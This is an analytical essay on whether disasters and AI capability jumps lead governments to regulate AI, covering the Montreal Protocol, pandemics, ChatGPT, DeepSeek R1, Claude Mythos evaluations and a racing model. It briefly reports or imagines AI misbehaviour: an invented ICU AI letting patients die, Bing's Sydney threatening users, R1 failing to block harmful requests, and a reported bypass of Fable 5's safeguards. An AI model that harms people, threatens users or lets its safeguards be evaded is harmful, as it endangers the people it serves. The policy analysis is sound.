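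The politics had become favourable too. President Reagan's administration usually opposed regulation, but Secretary of State George Shultz found the scientific evidence convincing, and the United States pushed for a strong agreement. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits because it expected to sell the substitutes, although these weren't yet ready for most uses. The protocol therefore began by requiring its members to halve CFC production and use by the end of the century, and they tightened the limits as substitutes improved.

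Scientists hadn't yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole when countries signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica supplied the decisive evidence that month, and the researchers announced their first results two weeks after the signing. The hole may have frightened people into supporting a treaty, but negotiators acted on a broader theory of ozone depletion that scientists had been developing for 13 years.

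### Three epidemics

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) killed nearly 800 people in 2003 before health authorities contained it, about four months after the World Health Organization (WHO) raised the alarm. In 2005, WHO members adopted a new version of the binding International Health Regulations. The old version required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, whereas the new one covers any event that could become an international emergency. WHO members had decided in 1995 to revise the regulations, so SARS sped up a reform already under way.

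Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. Critics blamed the WHO for declaring an emergency too late, and the organisation set up a new emergencies programme. Experts called for much better preparation, but governments adopted no new binding agreement.

Some countries learned more from a small outbreak at home than others did from a large one abroad. In 2015 another coronavirus disease, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), killed 38 people in South Korea. The government then changed the law to let officials approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and it used that power within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases in 2020. The United States, which had not had a comparable outbreak, lost weeks to a faulty test.

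COVID-19 fits the theory of focusing events badly. DeLeo and colleagues point out that experts had expected a pandemic, that it built up over weeks instead of striking in a day, and that it wasn't confined to one place. They tracked mentions of infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and congressional records from 1995 to 2020 and found that COVID-19 had a profound effect on both. But by early 2021 they saw little sign that the United States had learned lessons it could apply to similar hazards.

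Later events partly support that early verdict. WHO members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in May 2025, after the United States had left the talks. The treaty gives nobody the power to enforce it, and countries still had to agree on how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. This is a modest response to a disease that may have caused between 19 and 36 million excess deaths. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) blame this outcome on a weak WHO, national competition for vaccines, distrust of experts and the dispute over where the virus came from.

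### Five conditions, seven cases

Drawing on cases like these, people who work on AI governance suggest that a shock is most likely to produce an international agreement if a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests align and a solution is ready.

| Shock | Existing institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned politics | Solution ready | International result |
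|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mainly domestic | Voluntary reviews and guidelines |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not before the signing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Binding protocol |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding conventions |
| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding health regulations |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | Non-binding plan |
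| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Mainly within West Africa | No | Partly | No new binding agreement |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Origin disputed | Yes | Divided | Partly | Agreement without the United States |

These judgements are rough, but they show that some conditions explain the results better than others. An institution existed in all seven cases, so its presence can't explain why the results differed, though it may still be necessary. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how malicious software called WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017 and cost the British health service £92 million. The attack led to reforms in Britain but very little international governance. They attribute the weak international response to the lack of any international body with the authority to act.

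Countries can agree on lasting rules without being certain what caused a shock, as they did when they signed the Montreal Protocol before knowing for certain what had caused the ozone hole. Harm across borders isn't always enough to produce such rules, since Ebola didn't lead to a new binding agreement. A ready solution seems to help, particularly when negotiators can start from an existing draft.

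Aligned politics matches the results best, but this is partly circular, because it is easy to infer that the politics were favourable from the fact that governments signed something. To forecast with this condition, an observer would have to judge it before the negotiations, as one could have done in 1986 by noticing that DuPont had changed its position on CFCs. Seven cases are also far too few to separate the effects of five overlapping conditions.

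### The shocks that nobody remembers

These cases are also famous partly because reform followed them, so a list of well-known disasters will make reform look more common than it is. A better test would include every disaster, not just the famous ones.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) studied 85 countries over eight years, using governments' reports on their progress in 22 areas of disaster policy, such as early warning. Policy did not improve more in countries that had suffered more natural disasters, or worse ones, than was usual for them. If anything, it improved slightly less. Sixty-three of the countries reported improvements, but shocks don't seem to have been the reason.

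Individual countries differed widely from the average. Chile and Japan are both rich and both suffered unusually severe disasters in the period, yet Chile reported one of the largest improvements and Japan almost none. The data also have a weakness, because governments scored themselves. A bad flood might make officials more honest about the state of their defences, which would lower the score even as the policy improved. Natural disasters also differ from industrial accidents, after which a government can regulate the company responsible. The study is still a good reason not to assume that the typical disaster leads to reform.

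Countries sometimes agree on lasting rules without waiting for a disaster. In 1959 they agreed to keep military activity out of Antarctica, and in 1967 they agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit.

Public fear can make bad rules last as well as good ones. After the Three Mile Island accident, American regulators didn't approve the construction of another reactor until 2012, and new rules made nuclear power safer but also more expensive. Critics call this an overreaction to an accident that killed nobody, especially since much of the country's electricity came from coal instead, which kills far more people through air pollution. The accident wasn't the only reason for the long gap, because orders for new reactors had already collapsed in the 1970s as growth in electricity demand slowed and building costs rose.

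### Would an AI-assisted pandemic lead to rules on AI?

In August 2026, researchers who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight criteria for a successful warning shot, meaning an event short of catastrophe that persuades people to prevent a larger one. They applied the criteria to several possible events, including a pandemic started with AI's help.

| Criterion | What it requires | An AI-assisted pandemic |
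|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Plausible, since AI has widened the range of people who could develop a dangerous pathogen |
| Timely | It leaves time to prevent something worse | Uncertain, because governments could be overwhelmed while AI development continued |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Yes, according to the researchers |
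| Unexpected | It makes people reconsider what they believed | Yes |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Doubtful |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful |
| Response availability | A credible policy and people to promote it are ready | Not graded, because it depends on preparation more than on the event |

It would be hard to prove that AI contributed to a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 originated and where the 1918 influenza began. Even if investigators proved that someone had released an engineered virus, its genes might not reveal whether AI had helped to design it. The AI company could search its records, but it may not have kept the conversation, and it would have a strong incentive to stay quiet. A careful attacker could also spread the work over several accounts or use a freely available model on a private computer.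 After Chernobyl, by contrast, anyone in Europe with a radiation detector could check the Soviet government's claims.

A backlash is doubtful because AI would probably also help scientists develop the vaccine. Governments might conclude that they need more AI to monitor outbreaks and design drugs. The researchers see the same difficulty with a cyberattack on a power grid or water supply. AI's role would be easier to detect there, but companies would argue that defenders need more capable AI to keep up with attackers.

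The suddenness criterion is more questionable than the researchers suggest. DeLeo and colleagues don't consider COVID-19 a classic focusing event, partly because it arrived slowly, and an engineered virus might also spread for weeks before anyone understood what it was.

The researchers conclude that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. This conclusion depends heavily on their definition of adequate, which is a halt to the development of more capable AI. By that standard, mandatory DNA screening after a pandemic would count as a failure, although a government could adopt it without proving that AI had caused the pandemic. The framework therefore gives good reasons to doubt that a pandemic would stop AI development, but is less persuasive as an argument that a pandemic would produce no useful response.

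A relatively simple cyberattack can attract more attention than a sophisticated one. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got directly involved.

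### Whether people would recognise a warning

The founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, thinks many of her allies are wrong to expect a disaster to win public support for them. She imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and decides to let several thousand patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. Some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have made up their minds or stopped following the story, and some who accept the findings start to argue about end-of-life care.

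She argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already have an idea of what it would mean. ChatGPT's release was such a warning for her because she knew why linguists had thought a talking machine was far off, and she left her job to found the group. Campaigners should therefore explain the danger to the public before anything happens, as they would if no warning were coming.

Her hospital story is invented, and she chose details that would cause confusion. Investigators often find the cause of an accident, as they did at Three Mile Island, and aviation authorities routinely use crashes to make flying safer. But they can do this because they have the power to collect evidence and the public generally trusts their reports. Her story is more plausible without such investigators for AI.

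The writer Gwern makes a more basic objection in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who say they will worry about AI after a warning shot are in effect saying they will worry once something convinces them to. For example, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Many people found this funny because it couldn't carry out the threats, and Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to fix.

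A near miss can even make people less careful. If commanders nearly launched nuclear weapons several times during the Cold War and no war followed, one person may conclude that the world was lucky and another that the safeguards worked. Safety researchers call it "normalisation of deviance" when an organisation keeps getting away with a fault and comes to regard it as normal. After a disaster, investigators often find that staff had seen the same fault many times. The early, easily caught AI misbehaviour that Carlsmith would welcome as a warning could also come to seem normal.

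Three Mile Island released so little radiation that it was close to a near miss, yet it changed how Americans run nuclear plants. Gwern therefore goes too far in saying that there will be no warning shots. People already feared reactors and had a rough idea of what a meltdown meant, which is what the founder of PauseAI US says a warning needs. Her argument and Gwern's both give governments another reason to name warning signs in advance, since officials would find it harder to dismiss an event they had already listed.

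Some campaigners think that governments won't need a warning to act, because an AI catastrophe could kill the politicians themselves. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. But when American officials understood in the early 1940s what a nuclear weapon could do, they hurried to build one before Germany did.

### Preparing for a crisis

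Wilkinson and colleagues accept that foresight alone is unlikely to produce a binding agreement on AI. The United States and China are competing for an advantage, most other countries want access to the technology, and international bodies lack expertise and power. They conclude that rapid progress "may only become possible" when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. They don't hope for a crisis, and they acknowledge that one could produce bad rules or none.

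Their main historical model is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks in all the major economies were in trouble at once, officials broadly understood how the losses were spreading, and central banks had emergency powers. Governments turned an existing forum of regulators into the stronger Financial Stability Board and agreed on tougher international standards for how much capital banks must hold. But poorer countries had little say in the new rules, even though the crisis had damaged their economies too.

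One recommendation for preparing for an AI crisis is to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now. Countries would settle the main obligations and definitions in advance and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until they were ready to sign. The agreements would have separate parts, so that governments could use one for an AI-assisted biological attack and another for a failure in financial markets. Other recommendations are that governments define the events that would trigger emergency powers and subject those powers to courts and public scrutiny, and that companies build systems that can be shut down quickly.

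This advice is sensible, and it fits what happened after Chernobyl, when negotiators could work from existing guidelines. It may be hardest to follow where it matters most, because governments that can't agree on limits for AI may not agree on a draft of them either. A draft can also go unused for years. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol that restricts hydrofluorocarbons, the gases that replaced CFCs in many products and turned out to warm the climate. The United States had a full text ready years earlier, which shortened the final negotiations, but other countries didn't adopt it until their interests had changed.

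An AI crisis might not bring those interests together. Wilkinson and colleagues think cooperation is most likely when a crisis harms all the major powers equally, as the banking collapse roughly did. A rogue AI agent that damaged only American hospitals could leave China with little reason to restrain its own companies, and might persuade American officials that they needed better AI to stop the next one.

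## How have governments reacted to visible jumps in AI capability?

Three advances since 2022 got governments' attention unusually fast: OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Governments mostly responded to ChatGPT by promising caution and to DeepSeek by promising to move faster. They responded to Mythos with a mixture of the two.

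### American policy before ChatGPT

American officials wrote a good deal about AI before ChatGPT, mainly as a source of growth and national power. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 for the events and statistics officials used to show that something needed attention. The overwhelming majority of these concerned economic benefits or competition with other countries, and very few concerned social or ethical harm.

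The documents often mentioned ethics but seldom followed up with specific proposals. Schiff suggests that officials found it easier to act on problems that seemed to have a technical fix, such as privacy, than on problems such as inequality, where a remedy might conflict with economic goals.

The White House considered catastrophic risk, a much narrower subject than social harm, in a 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. The US government was much more willing to act against a rival. In October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT came out, it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

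### The year after ChatGPT

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to the newsletter The Option Space, which describes the release as a policy window. Italy's data protection authority was the first regulator to use its powers, blocking the chatbot at the end of March 2023 over its handling of personal data. The authority lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes.

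People who feared a catastrophe also used the attention. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Thousands of researchers signed it, but no major laboratory paused. In May, the heads of four AI companies went to the White House, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. The statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war came out two weeks after his testimony.

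In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, let outsiders take part in the testing, and protect the models from theft. There was no penalty for breaking these promises.

President Biden went further on October 30 with Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests, but the order gave officials no power to stop a release. No publicly known model had passed that threshold at the time, so the requirement applied mainly to future ones.

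Two days later, the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and meet again, but set no limits on what companies could build. That week, Britain and the United States also announced the first AI safety institutes, public bodies that would test advanced models. At a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them.

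The European Union was the only one of these governments to pass a broad law. The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by use, with stricter duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing. That approach fit ChatGPT poorly because a general-purpose model has no single use. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on separate duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold.

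Arda argues in *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) that the EU set this threshold too high. He also objects to the exceptions for open-source models and the exclusion of systems designed only for military use.

### How much of this was due to ChatGPT?

The EU would probably have passed an AI law even without ChatGPT. The Commission proposed the bill in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Member governments had been discussing whether to cover general-purpose AI since 2021, and they included it in the position they adopted on December 6, 2022. ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, so they had settled the text before its release.

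But the earlier text left most of the details for later. The European Parliament added specific duties for the models behind chatbots to its version in June 2023, and the special treatment of the most capable models came after that. ChatGPT therefore seems to have affected what the law covers more than whether there would be a law. It also drew opposition. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation of these models, partly because France and Germany had promising AI companies of their own.

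ChatGPT seems to help explain the shift in Britain's response. In March 2023, the government published a plan for light regulation with no new regulator. By June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was planning a summit on AI's most serious risks. He had met the heads of the leading AI companies in the meantime, but there had been no disaster that could explain the change.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both deserve credit for prompting governments to respond, and GPT-4 gave experts the better reason for alarm. People who had worried about AI for years also contributed, because they had letters, test methods and policy ideas ready. Without them, governments might have treated ChatGPT mainly as a problem of privacy and cheating in schools.

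### The retreat in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order had lasted less than 15 months. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, arguing that the order held back innovation, so the repeal need not have been a response to any event in AI.

The next summit, in Paris that February, showed that the change went beyond the United States. The organisers called it the AI Action Summit, and France used it to announce €109 billion of planned investment in AI. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, but for different reasons. Britain complained that the text did too little on national security and gave no practical clarity on global governance. A few days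 later, Britain renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute.

The testing bodies survived. The American institute signed agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under Biden. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated the agreements to suit its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The EU's law also remained in force. The voluntary arrangements, which both officials and companies found useful, continued under a hostile president even though the binding order had ended in a day.

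### DeepSeek as a reason to speed up

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, released a few months earlier, on several mathematics and programming tests. People could use it for free or download it and run it on their own computers.

Investors were more surprised by the cost. DeepSeek had estimated that training R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, far less than people assumed American companies were spending. On January 27, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, because cheap training seemed to mean that companies would need fewer chips. But the $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or buying the chips.

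Trump called the release of DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry and told companies to focus on winning. Officials could have drawn a more cautious lesson, because R1 made advanced abilities available to anyone with enough computing power and blocked none of the 50 harmful requests that researchers at the technology company Cisco tried on it. Some governments restricted DeepSeek, mainly because they worried about where users' data would go. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app ten days after R1 came out, and Australia barred it from government devices five days later.

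DeepSeek reinforced a policy that Trump had already chosen. On January 23, 2025, before the market panic over DeepSeek, he signed an order to secure American dominance in AI. In July, his administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. But wanting to win didn't settle its policy on chip exports. In April the government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and in July it reversed the decision, partly on the theory that China should remain dependent on American technology.

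### Was it a Sputnik moment?

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a year, the United States had created the space agency NASA and passed a law to fund science education.

The comparison between DeepSeek and Sputnik holds for the public reaction. Both times, a rival that many Americans had thought was behind did something impressive, the news spread within days, and people overestimated what it meant. After Sputnik, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million was similarly misleading.

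The comparison with Sputnik is less accurate about the technology. Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, and the rocket that launched it showed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to hit American cities with nuclear warheads. R1 showed that a Chinese company could match, at lower cost, something an American company had already done. Congress also paid for much of the response to Sputnik, while private companies were already planning most of the American spending on AI before R1. OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion data-centre project the day after R1's release, too soon for R1 to have prompted it.

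Sputnik is a partly encouraging precedent for people who want restraint. The treaty that bans nuclear weapons from orbit came ten years later, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still racing to the moon. But each country could see the other's satellites and was willing to tolerate them.

### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it was too dangerous to release to the public because it could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave a small group of companies access so they could repair important software first. The group included Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as well as Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, which are named in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

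Britain's AI Security Institute also had early access to Mythos. It could compare Mythos with earlier models because it had run the same kinds of tests since 2023, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out. In the simplest tests, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

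A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from finding a way in to taking over the whole network. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the office computers before it reached the equipment.

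In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute cautions that nobody was defending the simulated networks and that Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but says it cannot tell whether Mythos would defeat good defences. A month later, a newer version of Mythos finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

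Some people thought the alarm was overdone. Their main argument, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cybersecurity tests and was released without causing a catastrophe. The absence of a disaster soon after a release is weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time and may stay hidden. But the comparison with GPT-5.5 suggests that governments were reacting to more than capability. Unlike ChatGPT, Mythos drew attention largely because Anthropic refused to let most people use it.

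### From a bank meeting to an executive order

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks on the day of the announcement to make sure the banks knew about the danger and were protecting their systems. Anthropic had talked to US officials about Mythos beforehand, which helps explain how quickly they met. The Bank of Canada met Canada's main lenders three days later, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting.

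The White House sought more government access to Anthropic's Mythos but opposed extending access to more organisations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met White House officials on April 17 while the administration was seeking wider access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). By the end of the month, the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, which Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) says would have more than doubled the number of users. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* (2026) gives security and limited computing capacity as the reasons.

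On May 5, CAISI extended its testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House also invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

The main change was to how long the government could examine a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and some people in the industry wanted 14, as BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains. The final version set the limit at 30 days.

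The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for classified tests of AI models' cyberattack capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government early access and work with it to choose the first outside users. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and repair software flaws, and officials had 60 days, until August 1, to design the early-access arrangements. All of this is voluntary for companies, and by its own terms, that part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

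Mythos seems to have been an important cause. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) refers to models that can find unknown flaws and carry out complex attacks with little human help. But the government's quarrel with Anthropic was another motive. In February, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source who described the White House's efforts in April as a way to "save face" and end the quarrel.

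### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in the second week of June. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards to block help with cyberattacks. On June 12, ten days after Trump had signed an order based on voluntary cooperation, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even one employed by Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

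The department did not publish the letter when it sent it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, gives two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

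It is doubtful that these powers extend to AI models. Officials often use a letter to a single company to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Mayer Brown calls a worldwide ban on these grounds unprecedented. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. None of this conflicts directly with the June 2 order, because the order's statement about licensing covers only the powers in one of its sections.

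The evidence behind the directive is also in dispute. A company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it reviewed the method and found that it exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and the government gave no public account of the evidence. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a law with clear and fair procedures.

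Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) notes that the directive departed sharply from earlier policy. In May 2025, the same department had announced that it would withdraw Biden's export rules on AI because they would stifle innovation. Because the directive singled out Anthropic, some people also suspected that the government was punishing the company for its dispute with the Pentagon.

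On June 26, the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The directive may still have affected how other companies behaved. Mayer Brown describes another developer that showed its new models to the government in June and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners.

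### When does a jump lead to restraint?

The times below run from the day each model came out or, for Mythos, from its announcement.

| Level of response | ChatGPT | DeepSeek R1 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5 months: company heads at the White House | 1 week: Trump's "wake-up call" | Same day: meeting with bank chiefs |
| Voluntary commitments | 8 months: seven companies promise to test models | None on safety | 4 weeks: three more companies agree to government testing |
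| A new public body | 11 months: British and American institutes | None | 8 weeks: order to form a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Binding rules | 11 months: Biden's order; 20 months: EU law in force | 2 weeks: Australia bars the app from government devices | No general rule by July |
| Enforcement | 4 months: Italy blocks the chatbot over privacy | 10 days: Italy blocks the app over privacy | 9 weeks: US export directive |
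| What lasted | EU law, testing institutes, companies' safety policies | More emphasis on competition, some bans on government devices | Testing agreements and the June 2 order; the directive lasted 18 days |

Governments responded to Mythos much faster than to ChatGPT, partly because of the institutions they had set up after ChatGPT. By 2026, Britain had a testing institute with three years of comparable results, and the American institute already had agreements that it could extend to more companies. Even if governments adopt few binding rules after a jump, the people and procedures they put in place can make their next response quicker.

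In all three cases, officials imposed binding measures fastest where an older law gave them the power, or where they believed it did. As a result, the measures fitted the older law's purpose better than the new danger. Privacy law, for example, has little to do with catastrophe. The export directive was meant to keep Mythos from foreigners, but an American criminal could misuse it just as well.

Trump was president for both DeepSeek and Mythos, so a change of party can't explain the different reactions. One likely reason is that a Chinese company made the first advance and an American company made the second. Mythos also posed a more specific danger, with banks as obvious victims, and AI had become much more capable in the 15 months between the two.

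Restraint in the case of Mythos also did little to threaten America's lead over China. Keeping an American model away from foreigners doesn't help China to catch up, and neither does giving American banks time to repair their software. The government did nothing to slow the development of more capable models, and Anthropic had Mythos 5 ready within about two months. Asking American companies to test their models after ChatGPT's release had similarly carried little risk for the country, because they seemed well ahead in 2023.

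### Why fear may not stop a race

Slowing development itself is much harder, because a government may fear a catastrophe and still fear a rival more. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a mathematical version of this argument, which he first circulated in December 2025. Two countries are competing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The payoffs depend on five quantities:

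- V is the value of the prize if the system turns out to be safe.
- π is the probability that it is safe.
- D is the damage that each country suffers if it isn't.
- I is the leader's cost of building and deploying the system.
- S is the share of the prize that goes to the country that comes second.

The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. The follower pays nothing to deploy the system but suffers the same catastrophe if it fails.

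Suppose that the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system has a 90% chance of being safe and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. The results for two sizes of catastrophe are:

| | Catastrophe costs each country 2,000 | Catastrophe costs each country 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | 90 − 200 − 10 = −120 | 90 − 2,000 − 10 = −1,920 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −200 | −2,000 |
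| Advantage of going first | 80 | 80 |

Deploying is terrible in both columns, but letting the rival deploy is 80 points worse. Making the catastrophe ten times as bad doesn't change this gap, because both countries suffer the catastrophe whoever goes first. In general, going first is better than going second whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), which doesn't depend on D.

A country expects to gain overall from deploying only if the prize, V, is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). In the first column of the example, this threshold is 233, but a country would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than about 11. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A more damaging catastrophe widens this range because it raises the upper threshold without changing the lower one.

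Fear can even speed up the race if each country trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a country thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 85%. In the first column, the country now loses 300 if it lets the rival go first, so the advantage of going first rises from 80 to 180. In the second column, the advantage rises to 1,080. Tan points out that the heads of several AI companies have justified their work this way. He concludes that a warning shot won't slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

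### What the model leaves out

The table has no row for the case in which neither country deploys, where both would get zero. Tan leaves it out because he assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will carry on regardless. If that assumption is wrong, the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. A country that expects its rival to wait should wait too, because zero is far better than −120, but one that expects its rival to deploy should try to deploy first.

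Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the research organisation RAND in which the countries do have this choice, and mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AI is greater than the advantage of being first. The two models differ mainly in whether the countries can still choose to hold back. Inspections might help by showing each country what the other is doing. Tan agrees that the leading country would have time to be careful if it knew that its rival was years behind. But he warns that a country that learned its rival was nearly ready might rush out an unsafe system.

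Tan also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. If the two countries shared the prize equally, neither would gain by going first and the suicide region would disappear. In the example, the follower needs more than 44% of the prize before leading stops being attractive. Tan suggests agreements to share the winnings, and a deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed a system without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the damage that one country suffers to remove the problem completely. In the first column that is 4,000, or forty times the value of the prize, which Tan accepts nobody could pay. A smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployment.

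So far, AI has not been a winner-take-all contest. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within months, and soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, GPT-5.5 equalled it on many cybersecurity tests. Companies that came second still had customers. Tan's argument is about a future system that could improve itself so quickly that nobody else would ever catch up. Today's products can't show whether such a system is possible, but they give some reason to doubt that being a few months behind is decisive.

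But governments act on what they believe about the AI race, and many American officials seem to believe that coming second would be a disaster. DeepSeek's success was evidence that a country can fall behind in AI and recover, but the US government took it as a reason to speed up AI development. These officials may need to hear that the US could survive losing its lead at least as much as they need to hear that AI is dangerous.

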